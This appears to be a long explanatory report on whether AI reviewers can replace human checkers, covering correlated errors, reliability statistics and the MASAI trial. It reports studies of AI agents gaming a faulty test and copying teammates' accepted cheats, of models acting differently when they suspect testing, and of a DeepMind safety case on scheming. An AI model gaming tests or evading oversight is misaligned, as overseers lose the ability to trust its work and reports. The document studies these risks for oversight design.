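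*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used this method on real scientific papers, inserting errors and comparing which ones six AI review systems found. In astrophysics papers, the correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, roughly moderate to high on THERP's scale. Two of the systems, a single language model call and an agent with tools, used the same prompt and had a correlation of 0.48. The systems agreed more about which papers were difficult than about which individual errors they caught, so a company that compared only total catches per change could easily overestimate the overlap between its checkers.

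### Estimating what both checkers missed

If planting flaws is impractical, the company can try to estimate how many flaws both checkers missed from the real flaws they found. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later counts how many fish in a second catch carry marks. If few do, the lake must hold many uncaught fish.

When two reviewers separately read the same changes, the number of flaws both missed can be estimated by multiplying the number only the first found by the number only the second found, then dividing by the number both found. If the AI reviewer alone finds 20 flaws, the engineer alone finds 10, and both find another 20, the estimate is 20 × 10 / 20 = 10 missed flaws.

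The capture–recapture formula assumes that the reviewers are independent. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the two reviewers would both find 8,325 of 10,000 flaws, each would find 675 that the other missed, and both would miss 325. The formula would put the shared misses at about 55, a sixth of the true number. The company also can't use this estimate to find the coincident-miss ratio, because the estimate assumes independence and so the ratio would always be exactly 1.

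The estimate is still useful as a minimum. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) study AI agents that choose which items a human expert should examine. They prove that when the agents' finds are positively related, the number of misses is at least as high as the formula gives. In their hypothetical example, three AI reviewers pass on 200 of 1,000 papers to experts, who accept 120. Among the papers that the third AI reviewer did not choose, each of the other two found 30 good papers that the other missed, and both found the same six, so the system missed at least 30 × 30 / 6, or 150, good papers. The experts accepted 60% of the papers they saw, but the AI reviewers had found at most 44% of the good ones.

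The estimate can instead be too high when specialists look for different things. Their finds hardly overlap because they divide the work, but under the formula, little overlap implies that much remains unfound. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the formula within each specialism.

Their other remedy is to have an expert examine a random sample of the items that nobody flagged. This requires no assumption about how the checkers are related, but the expert must be able to recognise a flaw that everyone else has missed. The expert must also read many items if missed flaws are rare. Counting how often the checkers agree takes much less work, but it can't replace the expert's review because the checkers may agree on the wrong answer.

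### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In the best-known experiment on independent failure, Knight and Leveson in 1986 had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program, which decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not talk to each other about the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

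Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Monperrus also wrote the case for ending mandatory human review.

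Using different tools often did not prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 87. The most common mistake was drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Another mistake came from an ambiguity in the specification, and a reviewer who relied on the same specification could well make it too.

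When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of programs written by twelve models for 224 programming problems. If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, they should share about one failure by chance. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%. Changing the model made failures somewhat more independent, but changing the prompt had almost no effect.

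Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was 24%. These percentages may differ for today's agents, because most of the models were small or are now old, and Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed.

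Neither study measured reviewers. A vote among three also needs two correct programs, whereas a single checker can stop a flaw, so the gains from voting don't measure how much a second reviewer adds. But the experiments show that working separately is weak evidence that people or models make independent errors.

### AI models judging the same items

Studies of AI judges come closer to reviewing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel as informative as 2.18 independent judges. The standard formula for this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't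 raise the result above 1/r, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Using models from different companies may not eliminate them either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the AI company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

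Part of this agreement would occur by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure that subtracts the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the difference by its maximum possible value. The measure also accounts for whether two wrong answers are the same and how confident the models are. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement.

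Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another family as 67% correct, although the larger model had scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). An AI reviewer might be similarly lenient towards a coding agent that resembles it, and Ghanem's ratio would detect this leniency.

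The same study compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If that continues, better AI reviewers will miss fewer flaws, but a larger proportion of their misses will overlap. The models date from early 2025 or before and answered multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for current models reviewing code. The study also can't establish that greater capability causes the similarity.

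### People and AI models on the same items

For a company replacing an engineer with a second AI reviewer, the crucial comparison is between a pair of AI models and a pair made up of a person and an AI model. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) made this comparison by showing 136 members of the public and four AI models the kind of photographs people submit in consumer disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods, mixed with AI-generated fakes. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models, and 0.26 to 0.34 between the human participants and any one model.

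All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. The human majority and the models' majority were both wrong on 15.2% of images. Based on the study's other figures, the human majority was wrong on 25.6% of images and the models' majority on 34%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 8.7%. The actual overlap was about 1.7 times that. The highest possible ratio was 2.9, which would mean the models' majority was also wrong on every image the human majority got wrong. The errors of people and models therefore overlapped much less than the models' errors did with each other, but they were not independent.

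These numbers count both kinds of error, though the models never called a real photograph fake. Each image had only two or three human judgements on average, so the human results were quite noisy, which lowers the correlation. Results from members of the public looking at photographs are also a poor guide to how well engineers review code.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares expert and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. When every point in one review was paired with every point in another review of the same paper, the two points made the same criticism in 20.9% of pairs for two AI reviewers, 3.4% for two humans, and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Part of the difference is probably due to review length, because the AI reviewers could make at most five points while the humans averaged about nine, and longer lists produce more pairs that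 don't match.

A fairer comparison is the share of one human reviewer's points that another reviewer also raised, which was 25.8% for a second human and 27.1% for an AI reviewer. So replacing one human with one AI reviewer barely changed the overlap, but reviewers on an all-AI panel would repeat each other far more. The study can't give a coincident-miss ratio, because it measured shared finds and nobody knows how many real faults all the reviewers missed. Still, both studies suggest that an organisation will lose more variety when it replaces a second human with AI than when it replaces the first.

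### Seeing another checker's verdict first

A person whose blind spots differ from the AI reviewer's can lose that advantage by reading the AI's verdict before forming their own view. Ghanem points out that they are then no longer independent of the machine. The nurses' primed checks had the same weakness.

Suppose the engineer and the AI reviewer each miss 10% of flaws independently. The company then starts showing the AI verdict at the top of the review page, and half the time the engineer just goes along with it. The engineer now misses 55% of the flaws that the AI reviewer missed, which corresponds to high dependence in THERP, and the share of flaws that both miss rises from 1% to 5.5%.

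The engineer's overall miss rate stays at 10%. Going along with the AI reviewer makes the engineer miss more of the flaws the AI missed but catch more of the flaws it flagged, and the two effects cancel out. A company that tests only catch rates would not notice that more than five times as many flaws were getting past both checkers.

This supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the verdict. Ghanem cites Buçinca and colleagues' finding that such designs reduce over-reliance on AI. The company can measure the effect by sending planted flaws through two versions of the review page, one that shows the verdict from the start and one that hides it until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. To measure how the chain performs today, it should leave the page as it is, because hiding the verdict would make the reviewers look more independent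 than they are in practice.

### Agents that copy each other

AI agents can influence each other in a similar way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

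Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the record where other agents could copy it, and 34% of the agents who saw a cheat there cheated too.

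Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256 with one planted cheat in each, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

Copying also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced copying, mainly when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

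Vaid studied agents that were writing code and did not test whether reviewers copy each other's approvals. But the same model with the same instructions behaved very differently once it could see what others had done. If two AI reviewers can read a shared log of past verdicts, the company should test them with access to it, because separate tests could make them look far more independent than they are in practice. The company can also hide each verdict until both reviewers have finished and keep rejected code out of the shared record.

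### What a high correlation means for a removal

When two checkers mostly miss the same flaws, removing one lets few additional flaws through. In the table of THERP levels, removing the second checker raises the escape rate by nine percentage points under zero dependence, 4.5 under high dependence and none under complete dependence. The same calculation works for a longer chain if the company treats all the remaining checkers as one.

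The same result also means that the existing chain misses more flaws than it seemed to. A company that assumed independence would have believed that 1% of flaws escaped, when the true figure was 5.5% or 10%. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the best of the four models caught 57.8% of the fakes by itself, and all four together caught about 61%. Removing the other three would have lowered the catch rate by only about three percentage points, but even the full panel missed nearly four fakes in ten, where four independent models would have missed one in ten.

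Before removing a highly correlated checker, the company should therefore find out why both reviewers miss the same problems. If the engineer has been following the AI verdict, hiding it could raise the engineer's marginal catch from 4.5% to 9% without adding staff. If both reviewers work from the same misleading summary, giving one of them the code itself may help. If neither change helps, the engineer's time would be better spent on a kind of check that catches what the AI reviewer misses. Cutting the post would save the salary but would not fix a chain that was already weaker than the company had thought.

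## What evidence should justify removing a checker

Suppose the payments company looks up its second engineer's record and finds 1,000 releases approved last year and none rejected. A manager who wants to cut the post can't tell from this record whether the second sign-off is unnecessary. It is unnecessary if every release was already sound when it reached the engineer. But the record would look the same if the engineer had stopped reading the changes, and then flaws may have been reaching customers all year.

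Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Both explanations predict a year without rejections, so the record doesn't help us choose between them.

To judge whether the engineer is still needed, the company could plant flaws and see whether the engineer finds them, or have a specialist reread a random sample of the approved releases. It could also trace the year's incidents back to the releases that caused them. And it should ask how the engineer works, because someone who phones the author about a problem before the formal sign-off may prevent many failures without ever recording a rejection.

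Planting flaws also makes the old record more useful. Suppose the engineer catches half of the planted flaws, and real ones are about as hard to spot. If five real flaws had arrived during the year, the engineer would have had about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of missing all five, so after a year with no catches the company could be fairly confident that fewer than five arrived. If the engineer catches none of the planted flaws, any number of real ones could have gone through.

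AI agents often overlook visible problems. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

A record full of overrides can also mislead. When self-driving cars are tested on public roads, a safety driver takes over if something seems wrong. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that passes by luck. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and watch it less, so takeovers can fall both because the car is safer and because drivers are less attentive. The count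 is even less reliable when people are judged by it, because an engineer who needs rejections to keep a job can always find something to reject.

### Accuracy of the remaining checkers

A company might look at how often the rest of the chain is right. This is useful, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can tell which verdicts are wrong, and that affects how much human review the system still needs.

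Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. Each system read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, then modelled a policy that accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a human. If c is the share of answers accepted, a is their accuracy and h is the human's success rate on the rest:

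Reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

In one evaluation, each system's confidence threshold was chosen on half the cases and tested on the other half. A system qualified if the test showed with 95% confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

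The size of such a gap depends partly on where the thresholds fall. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases, against 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target.

Chatrath and colleagues did not measure how well the human reviewers performed, but assumed that they would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them. They calculated that the lowest rate at which a system would still qualify was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A company that keeps people only for the difficult cases should measure how well they do on those cases, since their overall catch rate may be higher.

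Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on reading hazard statements from a European chemicals database. None of the models failed on substances with a single statement. On substances with several, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model in 30 of 70. A test using only single-statement substances would have shown no difference between the three.

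Reliability engineers call the mix of demands that a system meets in use its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this mix central to judging a model, whereas most evaluation relies on benchmarks. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 2% of ordinary flaws and 40% of flaws in the refund rules. If refund flaws are 5% of the total, the reviewer misses 3.9% of all flaws. If the company rewrites its refund system and refund flaws rise to 30% of the total, the reviewer misses 13.4%, even though it hasn't changed.

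### Seeded faults, shadow runs and trials

Seeded faults come closer to measuring what the company needs to know, because it can count the planted flaws that only the second engineer stops. But they cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than in ordinary use, which weakens the evidence from the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

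In a shadow run, the full chain still makes the actual decisions, and the shorter chain's decisions are only recorded. If the second engineer checks last, the company's rejection records already contain most of what a shadow run would record. Shadow runs are more useful for testing a replacement. A new AI reviewer could record its verdicts for three months while the first engineer continues to decide, and a specialist could then examine every disagreement. The specialist should also read a random sample of the changes that both accepted.

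Saved work is sometimes enough to judge whether a checker can be removed. Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same completed audits because the human came in only after the AI had finished. When a checker steps in partway through a task, the company has to run the new arrangement or simulate it, because a correction changes what the agent does afterwards.

A shadow run also can't show how people will behave once the checker is actually removed, because the first engineer still knows that a colleague will look at each release. Working alone, the same engineer might take more care, or might have too much to read.

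A randomised trial can detect these shifts in behaviour. The company randomly assigns changes to the full chain or the shorter one and compares what escapes. Meta's figures for RADAR lacked such a comparison. Even in a trial, habits can carry over from one group to the other if the same engineers handle both. If the company includes only low-risk changes, it learns nothing about risky ones. And when serious harm is rare, even a fairly large trial may contain none.

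Outcomes after a removal show what happened to customers, which no test can fully reproduce, but they are hard to interpret. The company may have upgraded its coding agent in the same month, and a flaw can take a long time to surface. Incident counts can even fall because the person who used to notice incidents has gone. Monitoring after a removal is still necessary, but it comes too late to justify the original decision.

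### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose the company runs a trial with 500 changes in each group. Four flaws escape the full chain and six escape the shorter one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the manager reports that the trial found no difference between the two chains.

But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 percentage points fewer escapes to 1.6 points more. Flaws escaped in 0.8% of changes under the full chain, so the result is compatible with the removal tripling the rate. A smaller trial would have been even less likely to show a significant difference, so a company could get the answer it wanted by testing less.

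A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. The company sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it will accept. It then assumes that the shorter chain is worse by at least that much, and removes the checker only if the data rule this out. Researchers have used this design to test AI in place of one of two human readers of mammograms.

The trial above fails with a margin of 0.5 percentage points, because the worsening could be as large as 1.6 points. If the two chains are in fact equally good, the company would need about 5,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin would raise that to about 20,000.

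In the clinical audit study, the reliability target was fixed at 76%. GLM-5.2 needed the least human review of the systems tested, at 10.9% of cases, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%. It did not qualify, because the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues also found that thresholds tend to look better on the cases used to choose them. When they chose thresholds to meet the target exactly, only 46% of the resulting policies qualified on new cases, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher.

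Choosing the margin means deciding how much extra harm is acceptable, which statistics can't settle. Even a margin of half a percentage point would allow escapes to rise by more than 60% here, and margins from several removals can add up.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the checker, because the checker stays if the evidence is unclear. This is sensible because the team proposing a cut usually runs the trial and gets the savings, while customers suffer most of the harm. A mistaken removal may also be hard to reverse if Mitchell and colleagues are right that reviewing skills fade.

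An existing check may never have been tested. Hospitals have long required a second nurse's check on thin evidence that it reduces errors. If every removal requires proof that the added harm is too small to measure, no checker will ever be removed, and engineers will spend time on useless sign-offs instead of checks that catch problems. Keeping a checker can also cause harm, for instance when an urgent security fix waits two days for a signature.

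The evidence required to remove a checker should grow with the damage that missed failures could cause. If a company can easily undo those failures, it can reasonably remove the checker on modest evidence and bring the checker back if things go badly. For code that moves customers' money, the people proposing the removal should have to show that it would not increase failures by more than an agreed margin. But those who want to keep the checker should have to accept a test with faults deliberately planted in the code. If the engineer responsible for the second sign-off has enough time and access to the code and still catches none of the faults, the sign-off protects nobody in its present form.

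### How many clean cases a rare harm requires

Suppose each release has a probability p of causing serious harm. If releases are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To show that harm occurs in fewer than one release in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 releases without harm. If one release causes harm, it needs about 47,000.

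At 1,000 releases a year, collecting 30,000 clean cases would take thirty years. If the second engineer were absent for a month and all of perhaps 83 releases were clean, that would show only that the rate is probably below one in 28.

The company could accumulate cases faster by counting individual code changes, but this works only if the changes are independent. In the study by Tunctürk and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered correctly in all 90 runs. Treated as 90 separate cases, these runs put its failure rate below 3.3%. But the runs covered only nine substances, each submitted ten times. If the repeats added no information, the upper bound is about 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size lies between 9 and 90. The same problem arises when a coding agent makes thousands of changes from one template.

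### The limit on what testing can show

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record can justify in software whose failure could kill people. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it. On their analysis, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

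t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For someone who knows nothing else about a system, a year without failures gives only an even chance of another such year, and one chance in eleven of ten more. These odds may seem too low, probably because people usually do know something else. Without that knowledge, supporting a claim that a program will typically run for a billion hours before failing requires a billion hours of failure-free operation.

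A good track record elsewhere adds less evidence than one might hope. If an observer starts with no opinion about a method and it has succeeded in all n previous uses, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has safely removed second engineers from eight other teams could therefore put the chance of success with the payments team at 90%, provided the teams are alike. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence with testing helps, but not nearly enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

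Other writers often cite Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit on the reliability that can be validated, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reply that they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They add that cheaper computing has made very long tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the test set-up and the means of judging the results can be trusted.

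A company could quickly run a million artificial pull requests through its AI reviewer. But if the model that marks the results misses the same kinds of flaws as the reviewer, it will count those cases as clean, and the 3/n rule will give too low an upper bound on the reviewer's failure rate.

### Adding earlier evidence without being too optimistic

Most companies know something about the failure rate before they start counting clean cases. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify their choices in that much detail. When the data contain no failures, an arbitrary choice of these probabilities can largely determine the answer.

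Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. The method considers every complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and reports the least favourable result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing it.

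Zhao and colleagues worked out the case where an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some less demanding bound p. After n clean cases, the confidence in that claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, a system that meets the goal has a failure rate right at the goal, and one that doesn't has a failure rate just above p. Clean cases then provide the least evidence for distinguishing the two. The table applies the formula to a claim of one failure in 10,000 with 95% confidence, where the goal was one in 100,000.

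| Confidence beforehand that the goal was met | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,000 |
| 50% | about 33,000 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the 30,000 cases required by the 3/n rule by more than two-thirds, while weak evidence nearly doubles them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar range for self-driving cars. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident.

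In the last row of the table, someone who is 95% sure at the start needs no tests, so the danger is that a company could skip testing just by being confident enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this starting confidence on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe, and on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify separately. The payments company might have a short program that blocks any second charge for the same order. It could justify high confidence in that program far more easily than in an AI reviewer.

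Researchers have since extended these methods. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) deal with test results that may depend on each other. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure, which may be more useful to a manager than a bound on the failure rate.

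### Why averages hide severity

All these calculations count failures, but some failures are far worse than others. Suppose 999 in 1,000 escaped flaws cost the company $500 each, and the other one costs $5 million. The average cost is about $5,500. But a sample of 100 escapes has a 90% chance of containing no $5 million flaws, and the company would then estimate the average at $500.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two failures this lopsided, in which one faulty change passed ordinary controls. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

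A company can set a separate limit for severe failures. The framework in *READY or Not* lets it cap either the probability of a named disaster or the average loss across the worst cases. The clinical audit study, however, counted every wrong answer equally.

Severe flaws are rare in ordinary work, but the company can plant as many as it likes. Suppose it plants 60 and the shorter chain catches them all. By the 3/n rule, the chain misses fewer than 5% of such flaws. If about one change in 1,000 contains a severe flaw, fewer than one in 20,000 changes would release one. Sixty tests are enough to reach this demanding bound only if the planted flaws resemble real ones and the company knows how often real ones occur.

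### When evidence expires

Evidence about a chain applies to the models, people and work that were in it when the evidence was collected. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and may differ greatly from one user to another.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a self-driving car needs after a software update. Suppose the car had already driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If its maker is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the maker is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more. If the maker is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version required, because the strong earlier evidence was about the first version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, also treat old records conservatively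 when a supposedly better system takes over.

An AI reviewer needs new tests even if it has a history of improvement. It may get better with five updates in a row and worse with the sixth, and a forecast based on the trend would miss the decline until failures appeared. The company may not even know that an update has happened. Tunctürk and colleagues identified two of their three models by general names with no dated version, so a supplier could change the model without changing the name.

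Under the rules that Chatrath and colleagues propose, a company must rerun its tests if it changes the agent, the agent's tools or the kind of work. If it only raises its reliability target, it can recalculate from saved results. If it changes its definition of a successful result, it can regrade the old work, as long as the logs contain everything required to apply the new definition.

A human checker's results also go out of date. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that the quality of review can fall when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. If the first engineer takes over the second's duties, they will have less time than when their catch rate was measured, so that rate may no longer hold.

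### Setting out the argument and its objections

A safety case uses such evidence to support each step of a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It should also list its defeaters, the specific objections that would undermine a step if true, and either answer each one or mark it as unresolved.

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests suggested that this model did not have both.

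*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six outside reviewers, who spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its reasoning and open about its tests. But they found no definition of severe harm, so they set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They also found no explanation of how long the conclusion would hold, even though DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on. Nor could they tell whether the case had affected the decision to deploy the model.

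The reviewers' strongest objection is to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. This premise was the basis for the case's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth, and the evidence for it was a brief analogy with employees. The reviewers cite Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, where ordinary oversight failed although nobody was hiding anything. Those were accidents, so they don't show how often a scheming model would succeed, but they do show that the premise is too strong.

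According to the review, outsiders should read such arguments because developers who write their own safety cases have an interest in the conclusion and tend to notice the evidence that supports it. A manager arguing to remove a checker is in the same position.

The payments company's main claim might be that, with the current agent, AI reviewer and workload, dropping the second sign-off will add no more than one serious escape in five years. One objection is that the planted flaws were easier to catch than real ones. The company could answer this by planting copies of flaws that caused past incidents. Another objection is that the trial included no changes to the refund rules. If the company can't answer that, it should narrow the claim to exclude refund code and keep the second engineer for that code.

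## Two tests of AI in place of a human checker

Swedish researchers and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have already put AI in a human checker's place, as the payments company would. The Swedish researchers did so in breast screening and followed more than 100,000 women. Their trial took years because it measured harm to patients. Anthropic did so for the commands that its coding agent runs, and compared the AI's decisions with those of 1,053 people. It planted dangerous commands, which gave a quicker answer but left more doubt about how the AI would perform in real work.

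### How AI chose which mammograms needed two readers

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because one may notice a tumour that the other misses. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis estimate that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, the second radiologist reads nearly 2,300 mammograms for each additional cancer detected, and many countries don't have enough breast radiologists.

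The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the about 7% that scored 10.

The AI also helped the radiologists who remained. They could see every risk score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they first looked unaided and then saw marks around anything suspicious. The trial therefore tested removing one checker and giving the other a new tool at the same time, rather than removal alone.

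Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers after seeing a high score and raise fewer false alarms after seeing a low one. This deliberately gives up some of the radiologists' independence from the AI. A radiologist who sees a low score may also search less carefully, and Lång and colleagues warn that people could rely too much on the AI over time.

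The two readings in standard double reading weren't fully independent either, because the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is normal in that part of Sweden. Two radiologists working separately might have been harder for the AI group to match.

An interim safety analysis covered about 80,000 women. The researchers could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had dropped to three cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group. The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings.

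Most of the saving came from low-scoring mammograms, in which radiologists found very few cancers. They found six among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, 30 among the 6,351 with scores of 8 or 9, and 208 among the 2,875 with a score of 10.

The meta-analysis and the standard group's detection rate imply that a second reader raises detection by about 9%. Single readers in the AI group found 36 cancers, so second readers might have found three or four more by doing almost 37,000 extra readings. This rough estimate assumes that second readers increase detection by the same proportion among low-risk mammograms as elsewhere, which nobody tested.

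### What happened to the women afterwards

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial used this rate because counting the cancers that radiologists found can't reveal the ones they missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women, 19 of whom they excluded from the analysis, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The case counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

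| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity, the equivalent of a catch rate, is the share of these cancers that screening found, with the interval cancers counted in the total. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared.

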